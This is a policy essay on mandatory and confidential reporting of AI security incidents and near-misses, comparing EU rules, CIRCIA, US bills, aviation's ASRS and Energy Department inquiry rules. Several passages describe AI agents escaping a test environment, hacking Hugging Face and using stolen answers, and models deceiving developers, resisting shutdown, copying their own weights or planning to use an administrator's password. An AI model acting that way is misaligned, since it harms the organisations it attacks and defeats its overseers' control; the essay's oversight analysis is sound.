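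The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention near-misses. The Code mentions them as something for developers to consider when they identify and reassess their models' risks, but it sets no deadline for reporting them. The NIS 2 Directive, which covers cybersecurity in general, similarly requires companies to report significant incidents but makes reporting near-misses voluntary. European legislators had a definition of a near-miss available and chose not to require companies to report near-misses, which is close to what the Forum recommends.

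### CIRCIA and the stolen password

American cybersecurity law has a similar model in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Congress passed it in 2022, after a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline interrupted fuel supplies on the East Coast. Kauffman's *CIRCIA pushes CISA from partner to regulator in cybersecurity* describes how the law moves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) away from years of voluntary collaboration with companies. A company must report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

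CISA's 2024 proposed rule under CIRCIA covers only "substantial" incidents, such as a serious loss of confidentiality or a disruption of the company's operations. An incident generally wouldn't qualify if one user lost a password to a fraudulent message but a second login check kept the attacker out, which is almost exactly what happened to the engineer. An electric utility would have to consider whether the same login was a reportable attempt, while a company under CIRCIA could fix the problem without reporting it. A theft of weights would probably count as substantial, but whether a particular lab has to report at all depends on which companies the final rule covers.

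Companies do not have to file reports under CIRCIA until CISA issues that final rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline, and HackerOne's *Report Smarter, Not Harder* still discusses the rule as a proposal. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay researchers to find security flaws, gives a concrete version of the Forum's fear about sharing. The proposal exempts testing that a company has invited, but HackerOne warns that companies will be less willing to deal with researchers if an uninvited researcher's discovery could oblige them to file a report. AI labs also depend on outside researchers, so a rule requiring reports of attempts would need a clear exemption for good-faith research.

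The debate over CIRCIA also produced a more sceptical case for a high threshold. Soon after the pipeline attack, the law firm Wiley argued in *Cyber Proposals Should Reject Impractical Obligations and Victim Shaming* that a far narrower duty, limited to severe incidents, could meet the government's needs while burdening companies much less. It added that policymakers hadn't checked whether the mandatory reports they already received had produced any useful intelligence. Later, at a U.S. House hearing, one speaker called cyber reporting "cumbersome and oftentimes redundant" and said it took resources away from security.

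CSIS's *Are Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Working?* examined whether incident reports had led government agencies to act, for example by helping the victim, warning other companies or beginning an enforcement action. It found little sign of this, although at the time CIRCIA had no final rule and the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule for public companies was less than a year old. One security chief did report more frequent contact with the company's board since the SEC's rule began. This is weak evidence for either side. It is also a problem for those who want a high threshold, because their case is weaker too if agencies don't act on reports of serious incidents.

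### Bills in Congress

Several bills from 2026 would change what American labs have to report. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, defines a critical safety incident using four triggers. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of these require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, deception by a model against its developer, and loss of control. Its author, who isn't a lawyer, thinks a model that breaks out of a test environment would count as loss of control.

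Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. In September, Jay Obernolte, one of the lawmakers behind the package, said he hoped for a hearing in November, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged senators in a coalition letter not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The FRONTIER Act would be stronger than the state laws on the theft of weights, at least.

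Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about theft of weights or unauthorised access to them. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* adds that developers would also have to report models that attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. Developers could file a first report in good faith and complete it later, which partly meets the Forum's objection to deadlines that assume a finished analysis.

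Senate bill S. 5601 would apply only to large Pentagon suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover only companies that have or seek defence contracts worth at least $100 million for AI, and that either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did.

A bipartisan Senate bill would require suppliers to report known or suspected material incidents, such as espionage, theft or sabotage, and to recertify their information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report anything that presents an acute national security risk. They would have seven days to report material vulnerabilities and worrying conduct, starting when they discover that the issue is material, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand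 its oversight*. The Vanguard USA noted that the bill was still in committee in late October.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, one of the two sponsors of S. 5601, had already introduced a broader bill in June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. That bill's definition of a covered incident includes "credible evidence indicating attempts" to steal weights, as well as attempts by a model to copy out its own weights. It also covers foreign adversaries who try to obtain sensitive information through insiders or deception, which might include the fake recruiter. Of all these texts, it is the closest to FERC's approach to the grid.

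| Law or bill | Theft of weights that injures nobody | Failed theft by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably covered | Not covered |
| CIRCIA, as CISA proposed it in 2024 | Probably covered, if the lab is | Generally not covered |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Covered | Not covered if nobody reached the weights |
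| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Covered | Probably not covered |
| S. 5601 (bill) | Covered for large Pentagon suppliers | Possibly, if it presents an acute national security risk |
| Gillibrand's June bill | Covered for Pentagon suppliers | Covered, if the evidence is credible |

Most of these texts therefore share the Forum's position on failed attempts. They differ from the state laws on successful thefts, which most of them would cover even if no one has been injured.

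### Knowing the answer before reporting

Arnold and Llerena wrote their critique of the state laws after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report the incident. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply, and all of its conditions have to be met.

The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but public accounts didn't show whether they tried to hide this. The condition about tests was arguably met, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

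Their main objection is that the laws make a developer determine whether a model deceived it, or whether the model's behaviour points to a larger danger, before it owes a report. Yet the report is meant to give the government the information it needs to answer these questions. Answering them usually takes an investigation, so a developer that investigates less may also have less to report.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. More generally, they want the duty to report to depend on whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. An event could qualify because it was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or showed a failure of safety or security. The stolen password might qualify as a security failure, since one barrier failed. They think a wide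 definition is reasonable when the report is short, and that legislators can keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures.

They also list questions that a useful report on the Hugging Face breach would answer, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar earlier events should have alerted the developer. A lab can answer the last question only if it has kept a record of its near-misses, whether or not it had to report them at the time.

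Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, supports federal reporting for a different reason. He thinks the recent testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, rather than from models outsmarting their developers. Congress could plausibly respond with an incident-reporting regime. His argument doesn't depend much on whether the newest models are as dangerous as their makers claim.

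If Thallam is right, the definition of the fourth kind of incident has the wrong focus. It requires the developer to consider deception and catastrophic risk, when the most useful fact may be that somebody left a network route open. A report of that mistake would help other labs even if no agent had found the route yet. A defender of a high threshold could reply that, if good standards already exist, it would be simpler to make labs follow them and send in auditors than to collect reports from labs that didn't. That is fair, but an auditor who visits once a year may miss a route that was open for a weekend.

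People also disagree about which government should act. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress must act rather than the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. This seems right for weight theft, since a state emergency office can do little about a foreign intelligence service.

### What defenders of a high threshold can answer

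Defenders can keep near-misses out of mandatory reports without accepting the state definition. They can agree that a lab should report any confirmed access to its weights, with or without an injury, as the FRONTIER Act would require. This threshold is still high, but it's easier to apply than the present one, because staff can check their logs for access to the weights but can't check whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Defenders can also borrow CIRCIA's test of reasonable belief, so that the duty to report begins before the lab is certain. Those two changes would answer much of the objection that a lab has to know the answer before it can tell whether to report.

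A duty to report whatever would change the government's beliefs is also vaguer than a test of harm. A lab would have to guess what the government already believes, and two labs could honestly guess differently, which could lead to the inconsistent reports that the Forum warns about. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators refine the definition through later rules. But FERC also left the details of "attempt" for later, and utilities still apply their own definitions.

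The White House's recent approach has the same problem. In October 2026, its Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and then put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Immediate disclosure is hard to carry out until somebody defines an incident. A lab could respond by reporting everything, or only what it expects the press to find out.

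The argument about the number of reports works against a rule that makes labs file a separate notice for every failed login, but it is weaker against the periodic reports that Arnold and Llerena suggest, which companies could combine and anonymise. For urgent events, a lab could send a simple notice first and the details later. A quarterly summary of failed attempts wouldn't bury an urgent report of a theft if the two arrive separately. The Forum's own distinction between sharing and reporting would help here, since a summary for collective learning needs different readers and deadlines from a notice about stolen weights.

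Government capacity is a more serious concern, and both sides recognise it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit in a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. A legislature that can afford only a small team of analysts might reasonably begin with confirmed thefts and add failed attempts once the team can handle them. Until then, a group that fails at one lab can try the next before anyone connects the two attempts, unless the labs warn each other voluntarily.

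The case for a high threshold is weakest in assuming that labs will report near-misses voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies which volunteer information attract more scrutiny than companies which keep quiet. NIST, NSA and CISA have created voluntary channels for near-misses, but Hoefer notes that a candid report may record what failed, what the engineers knew and when the company found out. Details that could help another lab prevent an attack could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. Labs may therefore keep near-misses to themselves unless the law limits how others can use the reports.

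## The case for confidential reporting without penalty

American aviation has had limits of this kind for fifty years. Pilots and other aviation workers can report mistakes, including their own, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, can't use the reports to punish anyone unless they involve an accident or a crime.

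The FAA set up the system after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountaintop. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for sharing the details with pilots at other airlines.

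A lab that stops an outsider with a stolen password is in much the same position as the first airline, because the warning may be most useful to somebody else. A legal duty to report attempts can get such warnings out, but it does little to reveal mistakes that leave no record, such as a researcher telling a fake recruiter slightly too much before ending the call. The best argument for confidential reporting is that people may volunteer this information if they trust it won't be held against them.

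### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

Suppose an airline pilot misreads an instruction and descends 1,000 feet below her assigned altitude. No other aircraft is nearby, and she climbs back as soon as she notices. She has still broken a regulation, and the FAA could fine her or suspend her pilot's certificate.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else who notices an actual or potential safety problem can report it to NASA. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports. Just over half came from airline and air taxi pilots. General aviation pilots, who include most private flyers, sent 1,418, flight attendants sent 1,302, and controllers and mechanics sent about 260 each.

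The FAA pays for the system, but NASA receives the reports. An early form carried the FAA's name and promised no disciplinary action if people reported an incident within five days. A pilot might still have hesitated to describe her mistake to the agency that could suspend her certificate. The FAA turned to NASA because NASA was separate from the bodies that enforce the rules and investigate accidents.

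An analyst at NASA reads the report and removes anything that could identify the pilot, while keeping the important details of the incident. NASA date-stamps the strip of the form with her name on it and returns it to her as proof that she filed. If the report points to a hazard, such as a confusing procedure at one airport, NASA can send an alert to whoever has the authority to fix it. It sent 36 alerts in February 2026. It also puts selected reports in a public database and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter.

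A federal regulation, which AVweb's *ASRS* quotes, bars the FAA from using the pilot's report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. But the FAA may learn about the descent in another way, for example from radar data. It can then still find that she broke the rule, but it will waive the fine or suspension if she meets NASA's published conditions:

- she broke the rule inadvertently, not deliberately;
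- the event involved no accident or crime, and didn't show that she lacked the qualifications or competence to fly;
- the FAA had not found her guilty of another violation in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she filed her report in time.

The FAA waives the penalty because it sees filing a report as a sign of "a constructive attitude", according to the policy reproduced in a NASA (2021) presentation on cybersecurity. Pilots used to have to file within ten days of the flight. The FAA later relaxed this, according to *Time to file a NASA report* by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), and the ten days can now start when the pilot became aware of the violation, or should have.

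If someone reports an accident or a crime such as a hijacking, NASA passes the report to the responsible agency with the reporter's name still on it. If a pilot deliberately breaks a rule without committing a crime, she gets no waiver of the penalty, but the FAA still can't use her report as evidence against her.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. In 2025 it averaged 11,000 a month, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. At that rate, NASA receives as many reports in a little over an hour as American utilities filed in five years under the grid standard. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since there are far more flights than attacks on control systems, and NASA accepts reports of almost anything that seems unsafe. Still, NASA's experience is strong evidence that a voluntary system can attract reports.

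People also file for reasons other than protecting themselves. In 2018, AOPA said that about 42 percent of the reports had nothing to do with broken rules.

However, voluntary reports are a poor guide to how often something happens. When the Air Charter Safety Foundation noticed a decline in regulatory violations in its reporting programme in 2025, it said that operations might have become safer or staff might have reported less. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented, but it can point to particular changes that the reports contributed to, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical phases of a flight.

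### A version for computer security

*That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity “Near Misses”* (Bair, Bellovin and colleagues, 2018) proposed a Cyber Safety Reporting System modelled on aviation's. Organisations would voluntarily send details of attacks and near-misses to a neutral party. Researchers and other companies could then use a database of these reports to learn which defences work and which mistakes recur. A 2017 draft suggested that the system might also offer companies an incentive to report.

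Steven Bellovin, one of the five authors, explains in *Voluntary Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* that they focused on near-misses because those reports are harder to trace to a company. Thousands of companies could report finding an intruder trying to exploit a flaw in Struts, a common piece of web software. But if a company reports that somebody got in through Struts and took the personal data of 145 million people, everyone will know that it is Equifax, the credit bureau that lost such data in 2017.

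The other reason is liability. Bair and colleagues argue that both civil liability, such as lawsuits from customers, and regulatory liability, such as fines, discourage companies from sharing what they learn. Bellovin says that a company's lawyers need assurance that disclosure won't increase either kind of liability, and regulators would have to agree to this. That assurance is easier to give for a near-miss because there may be no loss to sue over.

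A near-miss report may create legal risk for the lab later, even if it creates none at the time. If a lab reports that a stolen password got past its login page, and six months later a thief copies the model weights by the same route, the report is evidence that the lab knew about the weakness. A lab's lawyers will think of this, so a promise of protection would have to cover later lawsuits and investigations as well.

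The proposal was also partly a compromise. The draft concedes that compulsory reports and investigations would produce better data and make companies bear more of the costs that weak security imposes on others. It rejects them because they would be hard to implement and might cost more than they were worth. Bellovin had previously called for a government agency to investigate major computer failures, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does for plane crashes, but he thought the deregulatory politics of the time ruled it out.

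The draft proposes only that "some neutral party" run the system, by analogy with NASA. CISA has the technical knowledge but would be an awkward choice because it is becoming a regulator under CIRCIA. A lab would want a host that cannot penalise it and has no reason to pass its reports to anyone who can.

### The Belfer workshop and the Cyber Safety Review Board

Harvard's Belfer Center held a workshop in 2021 on what computer security could learn from aviation investigations. *Tensions persist, including security, transparency, and blame*, an extract from the workshop's report, describes a split between the lawyers, who concentrated on blame, and the engineers, who wanted to learn from mistakes. No participant offered a system that serves both aims. The report advises the designers of any system to choose explicitly between blame and learning.

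The workshop's participants repeatedly raised near-misses, which seemed to avoid part of this conflict. If at least one control worked, a lawsuit is less likely, and the company can present its defences favourably. Some companies seek publicity for such events. In 2020, the security company Palo Alto Networks stopped an intrusion, traced it to its server running SolarWinds, a program for managing networks, and wrote a blog post about its success. But it didn't investigate how the attackers had got into the SolarWinds software, so it didn't discover that they were using it to get into many other organisations. The report suggests that a deeper investigation, or wider sharing, might have exposed the campaign sooner.

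This example supports sharing more than it supports confidentiality. Palo Alto Networks was willing to publish its near-miss, and it doesn't seem to have stopped investigating out of fear of punishment. A protected channel would have helped only if whoever received the report had asked the right questions or had similar reports from other companies to compare it with.

The report also recommends a single desk for near-misses and incidents, because staff often can't tell at first whether an event is a breach, a near-miss or harmless. The desk would pass each report to the right agencies, follow up with the reporter and treat the report as evidence of a good-faith attempt to comply with the law. A lab could then report an event before classifying it. But if the desk passes reports to regulators, it doesn't shield the reporter from them as NASA does, so every agency that receives a report would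 have to honor the promise of protection.

Much of the workshop's advice was for the Cyber Safety Review Board, a body of officials and private experts that the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2022 to review major incidents. The board published reviews of a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, a gang of young hackers called Lapsus$, and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In January 2025, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was then examining a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies.

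The board was closer to the NTSB than to ASRS, since it studied major events after they happened and published its findings. But its interruption matters for confidential systems too, because a lab that describes its weak points to a new office has to consider who will control that office in five years. Pilots can rely on NASA's promises partly because NASA has held their reports through fifty years of changing administrations.

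### Sharing with NIST and the NSA

The nearest thing to ASRS for AI labs is the last stage of the voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It asks labs to share control near-misses, events in which an agent could foreseeably have broken its operator's limits but didn't, as well as control incidents. According to the summary in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this stage has three parts:

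1. **Affected parties.** The lab tells anyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, even if that party wasn't the final target. It gives their responders timelines and transcripts, and shares lessons with the companies that supply models, evaluations and computing infrastructure.
2. **Government.** The lab first files any reports that the law requires. It then voluntarily shares information about control incidents and near-misses with two centres. One is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the other is the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center.
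3. **The public.** The lab publishes details where appropriate, and as early as feasible, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds.

The voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, rather than only on which systems it got into. Suppose a monitor stops an agent that is planning to try an administrator's password on the server that holds the model weights. The report would include the agent's task, how it found the password, the reasoning behind its plan and what triggered the monitor. These details would be much more useful to another lab than a statement that the server was never at risk.

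Neither centre is a regulator, which makes them somewhat like NASA. But the FAA gave up a power it had, and did so in a binding regulation. Voluntary guidance from three agencies can't stop a state attorney general, the Federal Trade Commission or a private plaintiff from using what a lab writes down. The National Law Review notes that the practices don't address legal privilege, the rule that keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court, and advises companies to have a lawyer direct their investigations where appropriate. That may protect the lab, but it could also make the reports more guarded and less useful.

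A pilot can write to NASA without asking her airline, but the new practices are addressed to organisations. An engineer's account of a near-miss would therefore normally pass through managers and lawyers before it reached either centre.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Labs may get some legal protection from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, and distinct from the agency CISA). The act protects companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share *cyber threat indicators*, which are technical signs of an attack, and *defensive measures* (ABA Banking Journal, *Congress reauthorizes private-public cybersecurity framework*, 2026; MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

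The address of a fake login page would probably count as a threat indicator. It is much less clear whether an explanation of why a lab's own agent went outside its task would count, since there may be no attacker to describe. The Act therefore seems to fit attempted compromises by outsiders better than the control near-misses in the October practices. Even for indicators, a lab's lawyers would have to check whether the Act protects reports sent directly to the two new centres.

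The Act's future is also uncertain. It had a ten-year term and lapsed when the government shut down on 1 October 2025. Congress has since extended it for short periods, first to the end of January 2026, then to 30 September, and then to 11 December. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses.

The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked congressional leaders to keep that provision. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. Either the defence bill or another stopgap to fund the government could extend the Act again, but at the start of December Congress had agreed on neither,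 according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

It is hard to say how much this matters to labs. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the October 2025 lapse seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing. Companies may care less about legal protection than their lobbyists claim, or they may have expected Congress to restore it within weeks. Either way, a lab can't be sure that the law will still protect reports it makes next year.

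### What NIST plans next

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the results in November as Internal Report 8621. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists what participants wanted, including common formats for incident reports, consistent terms for classifying incidents and coordinated ways to share information. Common formats would especially help with near-misses, because two labs can only recognise a shared problem if they describe it in similar terms.

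Besides revising its general guide to incident response, NIST plans to set up a community of interest where organisations can exchange lessons, and to convene a task group on monitoring and containing agents. It will also look at what information labs need to share about AI incidents. NIST has set no deadlines for any of this, according to MeriTalk. Participants also pointed out that keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators conflicts with protecting the sensitive information in them. A lab faces the same conflict whenever it sends such records to the government.

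None of these plans would give a reporter immunity, which NIST has no power to grant. If Congress wants an equivalent of the FAA's promise, it will have to write one into law.

### Anonymity among a handful of labs

Bellovin acknowledges that anonymity is easier in aviation, because many planes land at Chicago's O'Hare airport each day. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Even with the company's name removed, a report that mentions an unusual chip, an internal tool or the number of agents in a test may let people at a rival lab recognise whose it is.

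But the FAA's promise holds even when someone recognises the source of a report. An inspector who recognises the flight in a report with the names removed still can't use the report in an enforcement action. Labs could have the same protection even if every reader could guess which lab had filed a report. In a small industry, a legal limit on the use of reports is therefore more important than removing names. Doing so is still worthwhile, since a court can't demand names the host no longer has. The Belfer report gives this as a reason ASRS removes them so quickly.

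A legal limit doesn't protect a lab from embarrassment or from competitors, so the host would need to be careful about what it publishes. It could wait until it has similar reports from several companies, including cloud providers and firms that test models, and publish only the lesson. For example, advising labs to check whether agents on test machines can reach the server that holds the weights would be useful and wouldn't identify anyone. The Belfer report suggests that the Cyber Safety Review Board issue public reports with classified appendices, and the host could similarly send the full account only to labs' security teams.

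Individual reporters are harder to protect. The FAA's waiver covers penalties from the FAA, but an engineer at an AI lab has no licence to lose and fears punishment by her employer instead. If only six people can use a server, her manager can easily guess who wrote a report about it. A confidential system for labs would therefore need an enforceable promise from the employer not to punish reporters, with conditions like the FAA's so that it doesn't cover deliberate theft.

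### Attackers and accidents

The aviation model also needs changes because attackers, unlike hazards such as terrain, can learn from published safety reports. A detailed account of a near-miss could show an attacker which barrier nearly failed, or that the lab has noticed him.

The Belfer report considers the second risk smaller with near-misses, because an attacker whose attempt failed already knows he may have been detected. It also argues that investigators gain little by hiding weaknesses that any attacker would quickly find, such as a missing second login check. These points are reasonable for ordinary companies but less convincing for a lab facing a state intelligence service, which may not know whether detection or a technical fault stopped its attempt, and would like to find out. Details of such an attack should probably go to security teams at other labs long before they go into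 a public database, if they ever do.

Speed also matters more for AI labs than for aviation. The hazard near Dulles would be the same six weeks later, but an outsider with a working trick can use it on another lab the same afternoon. A system that gives people ten days to file and then carefully removes names is good for studying mistakes, but it can't replace an urgent warning.

The exclusion for crimes needs the most rewriting. NASA forwards reports of criminal activity with the names attached, which makes sense in aviation because few near-misses involve a crime. Almost every attempted compromise does, because the outsider with the stolen password is breaking the law. A lab system that copied the exclusion literally would not protect the engineer who typed her password into his fake page. The exclusion should instead depend on what the reporter did. The engineer made an honest mistake,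 so she would keep her protection, and the host could still give the police the facts about the outsider. Someone who reports that a colleague tried to copy the weights should also keep her protection, even though the colleague gets none.

With these changes, the difference between attacks and accidents matters less than it first appears, because even a deliberate attack usually gets as far as it does through ordinary mistakes. Van Steen and colleagues classify cybersecurity near-misses partly by whether a person or a system intervened, which a reporter can often determine without knowing who the attacker was or what they wanted. Some near-misses at a lab, such as the open folder of weights, involve no attacker, and these are the most similar to the misread clearance at Dulles.

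## How nuclear and classified organisations investigate incidents and handle discipline

After someone reports a near-miss, an investigator has to find out why a barrier failed and whether anyone was at fault. The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has detailed rules for both. Contractors run most of its laboratories, so the rules have to work for private employers as well as officials.

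The rules a contractor must follow depend on its contract. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024), or Order 470.1A, devotes 42 pages to security incidents. In August 2026, the department's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), or Order 470.7, cancelled it along with seven other orders and reduced the rules on incidents to less than a page. But contractors whose contracts include the 2024 order must follow it until the department changes those contracts. The 2024 order is also the better guide to how an inquiry works, since the new one leaves inquiry procedures to each site's security plan.

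### From a suspected lapse to a category

Suppose a guard at a weapons laboratory finds an unlocked door to a room where staff keep classified documents. Once the guard reports it, the unlocked door counts as a *potential incident of security concern* under the 2024 order. The site then has up to five business days to make a preliminary inquiry, decide whether the event is reportable, categorise it and send a first notice. If classified information may have leaked, the site must start containing the damage as soon as possible, without waiting for the inquiry to finish.

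The five days start when staff in the site's incident programme learn of the event, whereas the grid standard's deadlines start only once a utility has classified the event. If the laboratory's inquiry official is still unsure of the category on the fifth day, they must report the event in the highest category that could apply, unless a federal security official approves an extension. They can lower the category later.

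There are two categories. Category A is for incidents that do significant harm to the department or to national security, often because someone lost, stole or exposed a major asset such as classified documents or plutonium. Category B is for less harmful incidents. Each incident also has one of three types:

- **Security interest**: an asset was lost, stolen or compromised, or may have been.
- **Procedural interest**: somebody broke a security procedure and the evidence suggests that nothing was compromised, but the same failure could lead to a loss if nobody corrects it.
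- **Management interest**: managers need to know about the event, but it usually had an outside cause. Examples include bomb threats and drones over the site.

The category often depends on whether an unauthorised person could have seen the documents. An inquiry official can conclude that a compromise occurred, that it didn't, or that the likelihood was remote. If the evidence doesn't support any of these conclusions and there is an obvious possibility that somebody saw the documents, the official must find a *potential compromise* and treat it as an actual compromise. A missing door log can therefore move an incident from Category B to Category A, so sites have a good reason to keep door logs.

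A lucky event after a compromise doesn't lower the incident's category. If an employee emails a secret document to an outsider and the department declassifies it before anyone notices, the site must still categorise the incident by the document's status on the day of the email.

### Formal inquiries without a proven compromise

Every security-interest or procedural-interest incident requires a formal inquiry. Procedural-interest incidents are the closest equivalent to near-misses, since nothing was lost. The 2024 order's examples include:

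- an unsecured door to an area where staff keep or use classified material;
- classified information on a computer network not approved for it, even if only cleared people received it;
- an intrusion alarm that failed without an appropriate response from the guards or another authorised safeguard;
- an unapproved device close to classified documents or discussions;
- a badge that the site issued or cancelled improperly;
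- a deliberate breach of the rules for protecting classified information, even if nothing got out.

A lab that adopted this threshold would formally investigate a folder of model weights left open for a weekend, even if its logs proved that nobody had found it. That seems right, because the same mistake may have exposed other folders.

Sites must investigate a broken rule this way only if it is listed in the order or in the site's own plan. The Department of Energy's *Incidents of Security Concern* (2023), a procedure for its headquarters under an earlier order, gives the example of an employee who carries classified papers through the building without the required striped envelope. Unless the papers were compromised or the employee has done it before, headquarters retrains the employee and doesn't treat the lapse as an incident.

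The 2024 order also makes it easier for sites to look for their own mistakes. A site that wants to search its network for badly protected classified files can submit a plan with the search terms, locations and dates. Once a federal official approves the plan, the site can report everything it finds within those limits as a single incident. Otherwise, a thorough search could lead to dozens of inquiries, which might discourage sites from looking.

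The order can require less investigation of a deliberate attack than of an employee's mistake, such as forgetting to lock a door. It lists tampering with a security system, or breaking through a barrier around classified material, as a Category A management-interest incident. The site has to notify a federal security official, but it doesn't have to hold a formal inquiry, analyse the cause or take corrective action unless an official asks for more.

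This exception has some logic, because the inquiry system mainly deals with a site's failure to follow its own rules, and the FBI or counterintelligence staff may take over when somebody else commits a crime. If the intruder may have reached the documents, the event also becomes a security-interest incident and requires an inquiry. But a criminal investigation is meant to find the intruder, not to explain why the fence was easy to cut. The exception would be a bad one for AI labs to copy, because many of their most worrying near-misses would be deliberate attacks.

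### What the inquiry official does

A federal security official appoints each inquiry official in writing. Inquiry officials may work for the government or the contractor, and need either investigative experience or departmental training. They can interview people who consent and ask for signed statements, but they can't detain anyone. They must also complete a course on the legal limits of an inquiry, meant to protect the constitutional rights of the people they question.

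For the unlocked door, the official would collect the door and alarm records, interview whoever left the room last, and build a timeline of events before and after. The official would then work out which safeguards worked and which failed, and use this to find the cause and choose *corrective actions*, the changes to equipment, procedure or training that should stop the event from happening again. If a self-locking door had a broken latch, for example, retraining the last person to leave would do little good.

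If the evidence points to a crime or a foreign power, the inquiry official must stop, write down the known facts and pass everything to the federal security official, who brings in law enforcement or counterintelligence staff. The inquiry can resume only if they send the case back. This rule makes it less likely that an amateur interview will spoil a prosecution, but a lab that copied it would need to make clear that engineers can still fix the vulnerability while law enforcement looks for the intruder.

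Inquiry officials who work for a contractor may have to criticise their own employer. As a partial check, if the federal security official disagrees with the inquiry report, the federal side must take over any further inquiry.

The final report on a Category A incident is due within 90 calendar days of the first notice, unless the site gets an extension. It has to cover, among other things:

- the person primarily responsible and any earlier incidents that person caused, or why the official couldn't identify anyone;
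- how much the person was at fault, and any disciplinary or administrative action;
- the causes and the proposed corrective actions;
- the reasons for concluding that there was a loss or compromise;
- the effects on national security and on other programmes.

A site can close the incident once it has finished the inquiry and identified corrective actions, even if the fault has not yet been fixed. It must still track those actions to completion and have a method for checking that they worked, but it can do this after closing the incident.

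The report on a Category B incident must explain why a compromise was unlikely, but it must describe causes and corrective actions only "as appropriate". This keeps the workload manageable, but it also means the order requires the least analysis of the least damaging incidents, which are often the ones sites can learn from with the least harm. The department partly makes up for this by requiring sites to track incidents and look for trends.

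### Infractions, violations and discipline

The inquiry official also has to assess the fault of whoever was responsible. The Department of Energy distinguishes four levels of fault in its 2024 order and illustrates each with examples. Applied to phones in secure areas, they look like this:

| Level of fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Inadvertent | An employee checks her bag before going in, but misses the phone |
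| Negligent | She is in a hurry and doesn't check |
| Grossly negligent | She absent-mindedly carries the phone in her hand and puts it next to a classified computer |
| Wilful | She knows that a colleague photographed a classified document to use at home, and neither stops him nor reports it |

An act is wilful only if the employee knew about the breach and then either tried to conceal it or made no reasonable attempt to correct it. This gives people a reason to own up early, because somebody who deliberately breaks a rule but quickly corrects the problem has not acted wilfully under this definition. The official might still find gross negligence.

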